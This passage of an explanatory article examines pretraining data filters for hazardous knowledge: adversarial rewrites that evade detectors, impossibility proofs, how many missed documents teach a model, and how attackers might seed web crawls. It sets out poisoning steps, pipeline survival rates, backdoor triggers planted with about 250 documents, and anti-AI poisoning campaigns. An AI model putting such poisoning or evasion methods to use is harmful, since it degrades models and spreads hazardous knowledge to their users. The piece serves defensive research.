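| Weight on rewrites in training | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 52.5% | 65.8% | 35.1% | 46.7% |
| 0% | 8.0% | 57.6% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 3.8% | 50.5% | 6.5% | 26.1% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 41.7% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The gains extended to attacks the detector had never seen, but the agent completed fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, stopping every adaptive attack reduced the share of tasks completed from 57.6% to 41.7%. On AgentDyn, the detector came close to stopping all attacks only when it removed so much text that the agent could do almost nothing.

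Removing harmless text by mistake might do less damage in a document filter. An agent fails if the detector deletes one sentence it needs, but *Deep Ignorance* showed that a corpus can lose many harmless pages without much effect on the model. A developer can therefore train the filter more aggressively on rewritten documents. The stronger attacks also relied on feedback that the writer of a web page wouldn't normally have.

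Liu and colleagues also tried training on slightly altered versions of the numbers that represent each sentence, without writing any new text. This worked nearly as well, even though the altered numbers may not correspond to any possible sentence. If this also works for document filters, a developer could make some progress without first imagining how people might reword a text.

### Do impossibility proofs apply to document filters?

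O'Brien and colleagues didn't test their filtering pipeline on documents written to defeat it. They call the pipeline a "tractable and effective method" for minimising proxy knowledge of biological threats, and note that a developer can add stages to improve its precision, but their evidence that it is tractable covers only ordinary text.

Two theoretical papers suggest that the problem has deeper limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. They proved that, for some models, a writer can produce harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof has four conditions:

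- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a writer can lock quickly but that take a long, fixed series of steps to open.
- The filter runs much faster than the model, so it doesn't have time to open the puzzle.
- Harmless prompts vary a lot, which lets the choice among natural wordings carry a hidden message.
- The model is specially built to recover the hidden message, solve the puzzle and follow the instructions inside.

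The standard puzzle is to calculate

r^(2^t) mod *n*,

which means squaring a number *r* again and again, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. Here *n* is the product of two large prime numbers. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help.

Ball and colleagues also proved versions that defeat much slower filters, including ones slower than the model. In these versions, the model either shares a secret key with the writer or publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. They acknowledge that their models are contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks. In 2016, a flaw that seemed theoretical let an attacker steal over $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

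The condition on speed often holds for training documents, though it doesn't have to. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took little compute compared with training. Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model would make the model unnecessary, since people could use the filter instead. But a developer might still use a powerful private model to filter the training data of a smaller model it plans to release.

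The condition on the model's construction is harder to satisfy. A developer training a model to predict the next word has no reason to build in a decoder for hidden messages. Training does limited computation on each document, and none of its steps would solve a long puzzle. The model would learn only the harmless surface text, and both it and the filter would miss the hidden content. Anyone who could solve the puzzle could read that content from the original page without the model. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that ordinary document filters must fail.

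Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make two arguments about judging the meaning of text. The first uses Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves that way. A perfect filter for malicious programs is therefore impossible.

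The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, where text and memory are limited, but that judging what programs do is hard in practice too. Most hazardous documents aren't programs, and a reader can tell what an ordinary text such as a bread recipe teaches without running it as code. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about nearly all documents, or one that removes every doubtful document.

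Their second argument does cover text of limited length. Suppose a filter allows a poem about tulips and forbids a bread recipe of the same length. Some reversible rule turns the recipe into the poem. If the reader might know that rule, the poem could be the recipe in disguise, so the filter has to forbid the poem too. The same reasoning applies to every text, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

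This proof assumes that the model producing the text can apply any such rule and that the filter has no information about which rules the reader can reverse. For training documents, the relevant reader is the model in training, which can't recover the recipe from the poem unless it has learned the rule. In the experiments on copied English, facts did not transfer between two encodings without shared tokens. If the developer judges documents by what an ordinary model could learn from them, the poem is harmless and the all-or-nothing conclusion no longer follows.

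Glukhov and colleagues also describe a simpler problem that applies more easily to document filters. Several harmless pieces of text can combine into a harmful whole, and a filter that judges each piece separately will allow them all. In a corpus, one page might explain how yeast works, another list oven temperatures for pottery and food, and a third discuss the proportions of flour and water in paste. None is a bread recipe, but a model trained on all three might be able to work out part of one.

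This needs no secret code or specially built model, though the trained model would have to combine the facts correctly. A developer can reduce the risk by filtering more than the hazardous topic itself, as *Deep Ignorance* does when it removes general biology pages. The developer could also score related pages together, such as those from one website. Neither measure helps much if the missing facts are in textbooks that the developer wants to keep.

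## How many missed documents does it take to teach a model?

A hazardous document that gets past a filter matters only if the model learns something from it, and we can't predict that from the filter's recall alone. Recall is the share of hazardous documents the filter catches, so a filter with 98% recall misses 20 documents if a corpus contains 1,000 hazardous ones and 20,000 if it contains a million. What the model learns from the missed documents also depends on how well they explain the subject, how varied their wording is and how large the model is.

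### How often does a fact have to appear?

Suppose a developer filters out baking as a stand-in topic, and *k* documents in the corpus give the right oven temperature for baguettes. If the filter misses each document with probability *m*, independently of the others, then

expected number of documents left = *k* × *m*

chance that at least one is left = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

With a recall of 98%, *m* is 0.02.

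| Documents stating the fact | Expected number left | Chance that at least one is left | Chance that ten or more are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | almost 0% |
| 500 | 10 | almost 100% | 54% |
| 5,000 | 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The same filter removes nearly every document stating an obscure fact but leaves dozens stating a common one. But real misses aren't independent. If a fact circulates mainly on a forum whose style the filter handles badly, most of the documents stating it will get through, even if there are only a few.

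*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in several quizzes. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that the documents caused the improvement. Larger models were better at rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

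That reassuring estimate is four years old and may no longer hold. *Beyond Data Filtering* warns that the most advanced models now learn so efficiently that very few missed examples might be enough to teach them.

The variety of the missed documents matters as well as their number. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that a model can memorise a statement and still score 0% on questions about it if the training text always presents the fact the same way. Later training on question answering didn't help. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its sentences or translating it made the knowledge usable.

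A model may therefore learn less from a hundred copies of one page than from ten pages that give the same information in different words. If a filter catches the original papers on a subject but misses the forum answers, lectures and translations that retell them, the error is worse than it looks, because the remaining text has the variety that helps a model learn.

### What filtering did to the *Deep Ignorance* models

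O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on WMDP-Bio in two ways. One test used the 868 multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess from the options alone. The other used 1,076 questions without showing the model the options, and the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Guessing scores about 25% on either test. The last column gives results on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

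| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing phase | Multiple choice | Options hidden | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Blocklist only | Blocklist only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Blocklist only | Both stages | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% |
| Both stages | Blocklist only | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% |

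Filtering removed between 35% and 50% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and at least 84% when the options were hidden. The missed documents may account for some of the remaining multiple-choice score, but so may general biology knowledge or skill at ruling out unlikely options, and the scores don't show how much each contributes.

They can't rank the four filters either, because with 868 questions each multiple-choice score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The blocklist alone catches at least as much as both stages together, but the two approaches scored almost the same (35.37% and 35.25%), so any hazardous documents that the classifier returned by mistake had no measurable effect.

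A filter that missed many more documents would give more evidence about the relation between missed documents and a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left the model they trained with the laxer threshold of 0.5 out of their comparison, but they released it, so anyone could run the test.

### Letting documents through on purpose

Researchers can study the effect of missed documents by deliberately letting a known share of the target documents through. *Beyond Data Filtering* did this with short stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. The researchers trained 64-million-parameter models and left a growing share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. A filter removes only the labelled stories, so leaving 20% unlabelled corresponds to a recall of 80%.

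They compared filtering with selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the target text but confines most of what it learns to parameters that the developer can delete. The steps are:

1. Reserve a small part of every layer for the target subject. In this experiment, it was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other internal units.
2. When a story has a Spanish label, let it change only the reserved parameters. The software does this by setting the gradients, which tell training how to adjust each parameter, to zero everywhere else.
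3. When a story has an English label, switch off the reserved parameters, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. When a story has no label, train on it in the normal way.
5. After training, set all the reserved parameters to zero.

With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through. Masking slowed this considerably. To measure the difference, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, and calculated

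leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens.

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses.

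The 965,000 tokens were 0.13% of the whole Spanish collection, which had about 720 million. Masking with 80% recall was therefore about as effective as filtering with 99.87% recall. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Masking made the model slightly worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English performance roughly matched that of the filtered model 80% of the way through training.

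*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* (Nardo, 2025) describes similar results for an earlier version of the method, tested on stories about forests and trees. With half of those stories labelled, filtering raised the model's prediction error on the subject by about 0.3, and the earlier method raised it by about 0.5. With only a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.15 and 0.25. A commenter objected that what the reserved parameters learned might spread to earlier layers during training. The low leakage in the later experiment suggests that this isn't a large problem, at least in small models.

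*Beyond Data Filtering* also tested masking on biology in English Wikipedia, with a model of 254 million parameters. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, so the misses were more natural, such as passages of biology in articles about medicine. A narrow filter removed only biology articles, while a broad one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well on each kind of text, as a share of its full training.

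| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Broad filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general knowledge because filtering left more computation for training on other articles. The broad filter removed only slightly more biology than the narrow one but damaged the related sciences much more. Masking removed the most biology and damaged them less.

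### When only a few sentences are hazardous

A filter can judge a document correctly and still leave useful text in the corpus. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents, a few of which quoted short French phrases, and learned some basic French. A document filter aimed at French would have had to delete those English documents or let the French through.

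The researchers avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens, using medicine as the stand-in topic. A small classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. The developer can then replace the medical tokens with a placeholder, or leave them in place as context without training the model to predict them.

For models of 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens was far more effective than removing medical documents. The token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, while the document-filtered model did as well as one trained with about 1/30.

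The document classifier had the higher F1 on its own test, 0.94 against 0.89 for the token classifier. The scores aren't directly comparable, because one counts documents and the other counts tokens, but they show how a filter can classify documents very well and still leave a lot of medical text for the model to learn from.

The choice of test also affects whether differences between models show up. The document-filtered and token-filtered models both scored close to chance on two multiple-choice medical exams, but the document-filtered model did clearly better when answering common health questions in writing.

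The researchers also made the token classifier worse on purpose by flipping some of its labels at random. If its original accuracy is *a* and the share of flipped labels is *r*, then

new error rate = 1 − *a*(1 − *r*) − *r*(1 − *a*).

The classifier started with an error rate of 11%, so flipping 5% of its labels would raise that to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further increases had progressively smaller effects. The Spanish experiment showed a similar pattern. Once a filter has missed enough text to teach a model the basics, further misses teach it less.

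Lowering the threshold, so that the filter removes more documents, can make up for a weak classifier. In models of up to 521 million parameters, more aggressive filtering gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge, provided the model was large enough, but it also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Filtering became more effective relative to no filtering as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers warn that this trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from a few missed samples. *Beyond Data Filtering* raises the same concern, citing research in which it took about 250 planted documents to give a model a hidden trigger, almost regardless of the model's size. Both findings can hold, because a larger filtered model may learn more from the same misses and still fall further behind an unfiltered model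 of its own size.

### Training against the removed text

*DETER* shows what a lower threshold costs. At the threshold that maximised F1, its document classifier would have missed 15% of medical documents. The researchers instead removed the highest-scoring documents until they had cut 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens. This raised recall to 99% but lowered precision to 45%. The F1 of 0.78 at the first threshold implies a precision there of about 72%, which gives these results for every 100 medical documents in the corpus:

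| Threshold | Medical documents removed | Medical documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises F1 | 85 | 15 | 33 |
| Removes 20% of tokens | 99 | 1 | 121 |

The developer catches 14 more hazardous documents but also deletes 88 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a model would learn from the 14 hazardous documents, which recall and precision don't measure.

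*DETER* then uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the researchers take one step in the opposite direction on the most clearly medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. This adds about 2% to the computation. To see how long the effect lasts, they fine-tune each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

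| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

The twentyfold rise at the largest size is impressive, but 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining data. Filtering alone looks worse, since about 50 training passages of 2,048 tokens each were enough to bring the filtered model level with the unfiltered one.

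However, when the filtered model with 521 million parameters caught up at predicting PubMed papers, it was no better than before at predicting the correct answers to medical questions. It had probably learned mostly the papers' style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues used questions to test their filtered models, which resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous papers. The number of documents needed to teach a model can therefore vary enormously with what the test requires.

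Suppression could also limit what a model learns from documents the filter misses, but only if its effect spreads beyond the documents used for suppression. There is some evidence that it does. *DETER* suppressed only web documents, and its models also got worse at PubMed papers and medical exams. In the smallest model, suppression had some effect even without filtering. But *DETER* didn't vary the classifier's quality, so its results can't show how many misses suppression would offset.

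### Is the dangerous knowledge in the removed documents?

Writing on X in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about filtering. Wei reported that removing only text directly related to chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those areas, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought effective filtering would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research.

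Kyle O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* study, replied that the account left out the details needed to judge it. O'Brien asked whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, how much related harmless knowledge the models lost, and whether harmless biology had replaced the removed text. It was also unclear whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

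O'Brien pointed out that filtering brought the *Deep Ignorance* models close to chance on WMDP without much damage to their general biology knowledge. Their scores were close to chance when the test hid the answer options, but stayed well above chance on multiple-choice questions. In Anthropic's published 2025 experiment, filtering also reduced scores only partially.

The two positions could both be right. WMDP tests knowledge of specialised facts, many of which appear in a fairly small number of papers. Practical help with a weapon may depend more on ordinary laboratory knowledge and reasoning, which a model can learn from textbooks that no narrow filter would remove. In that case, a filter could have 100% recall on documents about weapons and still leave much of the ability intact. The definition of hazardous text would be too narrow, and recall measured against that definition would not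 reveal the problem.

In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced unsafe images after training on collections in which a safety filter had found none. The rate of unsafe images was 15.3% for one such collection and 23.1% when the pictures were real rather than synthetic. Replacing the part of the system that interprets prompts with a safer version, SafeCLIP, reduced the rate to 9.6%, so some of the problem seems to have come from outside the filtered pictures. Image generators are a loose analogy for language models, which may combine harmless material differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a clean filter report as proof that a model lacks an ability.

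Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous text it reads later, such as a paper found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, and their filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They note that a person with the same search tool could find the paper without the model, which limits how much extra help the model provides.

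O'Brien also suggested that a company could reduce the harm to science by releasing a filtered model to the general public, then training a second version on the removed text for registered biologists. This works only if the company keeps control of the second model. Developers of open-weight models have no such control and few other lasting safeguards, so filtering may be more useful to them even if its effect is modest.

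### What changes when a writer chooses the misses?

The Spanish stories that escaped labelling were a random sample of all the Spanish stories. But the documents a real filter misses by accident tend to have low scores, and many of them probably mention the subject briefly or vaguely. A model may therefore learn more from a random sample than from an equal number of accidental misses.

Deliberate misses could teach more than either. A writer can make every page a clear, complete explanation and state the important facts in several ways. The calculation for the baguette temperature also no longer applies, because the filter no longer misses pages independently. If the filter has 98% recall on 10,000 other hazardous documents and a writer gets 50 pages on one obscure fact past it, overall recall would fall only to 97.5%, but the training data would contain the fact 50 times instead of perhaps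 never.

Masking might also protect less well against documents deliberately written to evade the filter. It tolerates missing labels because the reserved parameters become good at Spanish early in training. The model then uses them for unlabelled Spanish too, so most of the learning happens there. A bread recipe written in gardening terms might instead change the parameters that handle gardening, and deleting the baking parameters would not remove what the model learned from it. Suppression has a similar weakness, since it has to spread from ordinary documents to disguised ones.

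However, disguising a page can make it less useful to the model, as the experiments on copied English suggest. The most worrying pages are those the filter misclassifies but the model can easily learn from, such as clear explanations in an unfamiliar genre.

None of these experiments gives a safe number of missed documents. The stand-in topics were far more common than real hazardous text is likely to be. Biology made up 3.7% of the Wikipedia corpus, and even 1% of the Spanish stories came to about 7 million tokens. The experiments that varied how much the filter missed used models with at most 521 million parameters, and the researchers judged most of these models by how well they predicted text. A practical task may need several facts together, so a model could learn many of them and still fail, or it could lack only one, which the user could look up.

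A more direct experiment would train the same model three times on a stand-in topic, each time with the same number of missed documents. In one run the misses would be random, in another they would be the target documents with the lowest classifier scores, and in the third they would be rewrites that had passed the filter. Asking each model the same plain questions would show how much the choice of documents matters. Repeating the runs with 10, 100 and 1,000 misses would show how quickly the model's knowledge grows as misses of each kind are added.

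## Could hostile actors seed web crawls with text made to pass filters?

Someone who wants models to learn hazardous text could publish it on pages that the filter will probably keep, then wait for a crawler to collect them. This would be a form of data poisoning, which means placing documents in a training corpus to change what the trained model knows or does.

Seeding a web crawl with hostile text works only if a page gets through five steps. Some of the evidence comes from pages that activists publish to disrupt AI training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced such pages into Common Crawl, the large public web crawl, and FineWeb, a cleaned corpus that developers can train on directly.

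| Step | What has to happen | Best evidence that it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The page goes online and stays there | Activists already publish such pages |
| Crawling | A crawler downloads the page | Common Crawl holds 564 documents from activists' tools |
| Cleaning | The page survives deduplication and quality filters | FineWeb contains one of the activists' pages |
| Hazard filtering | The document filter scores the page below its threshold | Indirect: classifiers miss a lot of reworded text |
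| Learning | The model learns the content and can use it | Experiments with hidden triggers and simple false beliefs |

Hazard filtering has the least direct evidence, because the pipelines that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested look for badly formed text rather than dangerous content. Most researchers also test only part of the path from web crawl to trained model. Those who measure what a model learns from planted documents usually add them directly to the training data, which skips the crawl and the filters.

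The number of planted pages that reach the model is, on average,

pages published × P(crawled) × P(survives cleaning, if crawled) × P(passes the hazard filter, if it survives cleaning).

A writer can make up for a low chance of success at one step by publishing more pages, but only if each page succeeds or fails independently. If all the pages are on one website, the developer can exclude them all by blocking that site.

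### Getting text into a corpus

Early data-poisoning researchers mostly assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two weaknesses that could let an attacker change web-scale datasets.

The first attack affects image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Users have to download the images themselves, often years after the list was compiled. By then some domains have expired, and a new owner can put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, each with hundreds of millions of images. They bought a few expired domains from each collection they studied, served no images from them, and logged the requests.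 In six months they could have altered more than 800 downloads.

The second weakness affects Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of it taken on a predictable schedule, and a snapshot keeps a malicious edit permanently even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They doubt that anyone would reach these figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

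Unlike the image lists, Common Crawl stores its own copy of each page, so buying an expired domain doesn't change what it has already collected. To get new text in, a writer has to publish it somewhere the crawler will visit later.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely text posted as comments on other people's pages is to reach training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the altered pages through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus.

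| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At that rate, planting 250 comments in the corpus would take attempts on about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it achievable with automated posting. They also tried online advertisements, which failed completely because the ad text doesn't appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

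The estimate probably overstates how easily someone could plant hazardous knowledge. It counts every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although some sites require an account. It also doesn't account for a hazard filter. If a filter caught 98% of the planted comments, the attacker would need 50 times as many attempts, or about 9.6 million.

Another problem is that the planted comments were short, averaging 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Graf and colleagues chose a target of 250 because of an experiment on hidden triggers, but the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. A short comment has room for an oven temperature and perhaps a warning about steam, but not for a complete bread recipe with explanations.

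A writer with a website can publish pages of any length and doesn't need a comment section. But a crawler may never visit an obscure site, and cleaning is fairly good at removing text published in bulk. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes starting with 252.6 billion web documents. The developers removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then pages with a lot of repetition or common spam phrases. They also looked for near-identical documents, including copies on different domains that differ only in their headers and footers, so posting one page in a thousand places would gain the writer little.

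### What can planted documents teach?

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text still affects a model after the later training that turns it into a chatbot. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. They then trained the models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four attacks used a trigger, a string that sets off the planted behaviour when it appears in a prompt.

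| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, even with 0.001% of tokens planted |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Obeying harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Persisted |

The last attack comes closest to planting knowledge, because it affects anyone who asks about the subject. In one example, the planted text said that California is larger than Texas. But the test only checked whether the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The attack also used 100 million tokens of planted text for at most 100 such preferences, or at least a million tokens for each.

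It is unclear how well planted preferences last through chatbot training in larger models. Graf and colleagues planted product preferences in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then gave the models chatbot training. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. With 250 documents, the trigger worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest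 models' training tokens. With 100 documents, the trigger didn't work.

Learning to link a trigger to gibberish is much easier than learning to make a weapon, so we can't conclude that 250 pages can teach a model to make one. All 250 documents teach the same association, and the trigger hardly occurs anywhere else, so the rest of the corpus doesn't contradict it. Gibberish is also easy to produce, because almost any disruption of the output will do. By contrast, even a bread recipe needs several quantities, times and temperatures in the right order, and one bad error can ruin the loaf.

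The two tests also use different prompts. A researcher tests a trigger by typing in the same string the model saw in training, but tests knowledge by asking a plain question that may look nothing like the planted pages. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model may fail such questions unless it has seen the facts in varied wording.

Still, some hazardous facts might be nearly as easy to plant as a trigger. Like a trigger, a single obscure number has little competing text in the corpus, and 250 varied statements of it may be more than enough. Planting should get harder as a task requires more facts and as those facts depend more closely on one another. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more planted documents. They also didn't test whether triggers planted in pretraining survive realistic chatbot training, and one of their triggers slowly weakened as the model trained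 on more clean text.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless triggers in their own large training runs to learn which attacks work at full scale. Developers would learn more about how models pick up hazardous knowledge by planting an invented recipe. If the recipe had 20 facts, they could count how many the model learned from 50, 250 or 1,000 pages containing it.

### Campaigns already under way

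Some people are already trying to get harmful material into training data, though their aim is to make models worse. In January 2026, a group launched Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. AI crawlers that follow the links reach a practically endless supply of faulty code. According to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the group considers machine intelligence a threat to humanity and wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source involved in the project told the technology news site *The Register* that the group's members work for major US AI companies.

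Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's output and found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of it. Yet 93.6% passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, which checks whether a file looks like normal code. The pass rate for real code from GitHub was 95.0%.

The same study examined crawler tarpits, programs that trap a crawler by generating endless pages. Only 16.4% of their output survived cleaning at first, but a trivial formatting change raised that to 91.9%. A low survival rate for planted text may therefore mean only that its author hasn't tried to get it past the filters.

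So far, very little of this material seems to have reached training data. The 564 documents in Common Crawl came from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. The true total may be higher, but it would have to be vastly higher to make up a noticeable share of a crawl with billions of pages. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions the researchers found in Reddit communities that argue over AI involved poisoning. Many more involved image cloaking, in which artists alter their pictures to make them less useful for training.

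AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses data poisoning. The article calls it r/poison, but may mean r/PoisonFountain, where the developer of Poison Fountain posts. It reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries usually draw on pages that the system looks up when somebody asks a question, so the false claim could have appeared without any model learning it in training.

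None of these campaigns aims to teach models weapons knowledge. Someone who wanted to do that would need accurate text that the model learns well, while Poison Fountain needs only plausible text that is wrong. But both kinds of text have to get through crawling and cleaning, so the activists' success at those steps is relevant. A person seeding weapons knowledge would also have good reason to hide it, so a study that starts from public Reddit announcements would probably miss them.

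### Hazardous words in harmless pages

Conversely, a writer can put hazardous words into harmless material so that AI systems reject it. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes an apparent example. Veritas crawled 10,000 websites to collect fingerprinting scripts, which identify a visitor's browser by tiny differences in how it draws an image. One of these scripts had a function named as if it calculated lethal doses of a poison. Whoever wrote the script probably chose that name to make AI assistants refuse to analyse the code.

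Adding blocklisted terms to harmless pages lowers a document filter's precision. If the filter targeted baking, a gardening site that didn't want AI companies to train on its pages could add "knead the dough" and "proof the yeast" at the bottom of each one. A filter that used only a blocklist would delete them all. A two-stage filter would send them to the classifier, which might correctly label them as gardening pages.

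The *Deep Ignorance* filter removes a whole document if one chunk scores high. This rule protects against one kind of evasion but can make this tactic easier, because someone could get a long and valuable article removed by posting a baking recipe in the comments below it. Filtering individual tokens would limit the damage.

The tactic could also reduce recall indirectly. If many harmless pages contained hazardous words, a developer who was losing too much useful text might raise the threshold or shorten the blocklist. The developer could avoid this by adding such pages to the classifier's training data as harmless examples. But the classifier might then treat hazardous words as weaker evidence of hazardous content, which a writer of real hazardous text could exploit.

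### Who would have a reason to do it?

Anyone who can write text that teaches a dangerous skill already has the knowledge in it. Their reason for seeding a web crawl would mainly be to pass that knowledge to other people or to harm a developer, and there are faster ways to pass it on.

An attacker with an open-weight model can fine-tune it on hazardous documents or put them in the prompt. Either can be done in a day or so, and the attacker can choose any documents without having to get them past a filter. Seeding a web crawl means waiting for the crawl and then a training run, and it may not work. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt. Filtering alone is therefore not enough to make an open-weight model safe, even if the filter catches every hazardous document, including those written to evade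 it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could find such a paper without the model. That argument is weaker now that AI agents can carry out long technical projects, because a capable agent might help someone act on a paper they couldn't have followed alone. If so, supplying the text directly to an agent becomes more useful to an attacker, and seeding web crawls looks even less necessary.

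Seeding is most worth taking seriously for closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Users can't freely retrain such a model, and the company can check their prompts for hazardous text. If the model had already learned the material from seeded text, a user could ask an innocent-looking question that contained none of it. The user would still have to get past the model's refusals and any checks on its answers, but filtering is supposed to back up those safeguards in case they fail.

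Seeding could also reach many models at once, since developers build their corpora from the same crawls, and the developers would pay for the training. Fine-tuning a filtered model doesn't always work, since the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted it. An expert who wanted to help strangers could release a fine-tuned model more quickly, but hosting sites could take it down and users would have to seek it out, whereas seeded knowledge would be inside models that people already use.

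A saboteur might plant hazardous text to harm a developer, without caring whether the knowledge helped anyone. If the developer had told regulators that its model lacked dangerous knowledge, and testers then found some, it might have to delay or withdraw the model. Poison Fountain shows that some people are willing to work to damage AI systems, though spreading weapons knowledge is far more extreme than spreading faulty code.

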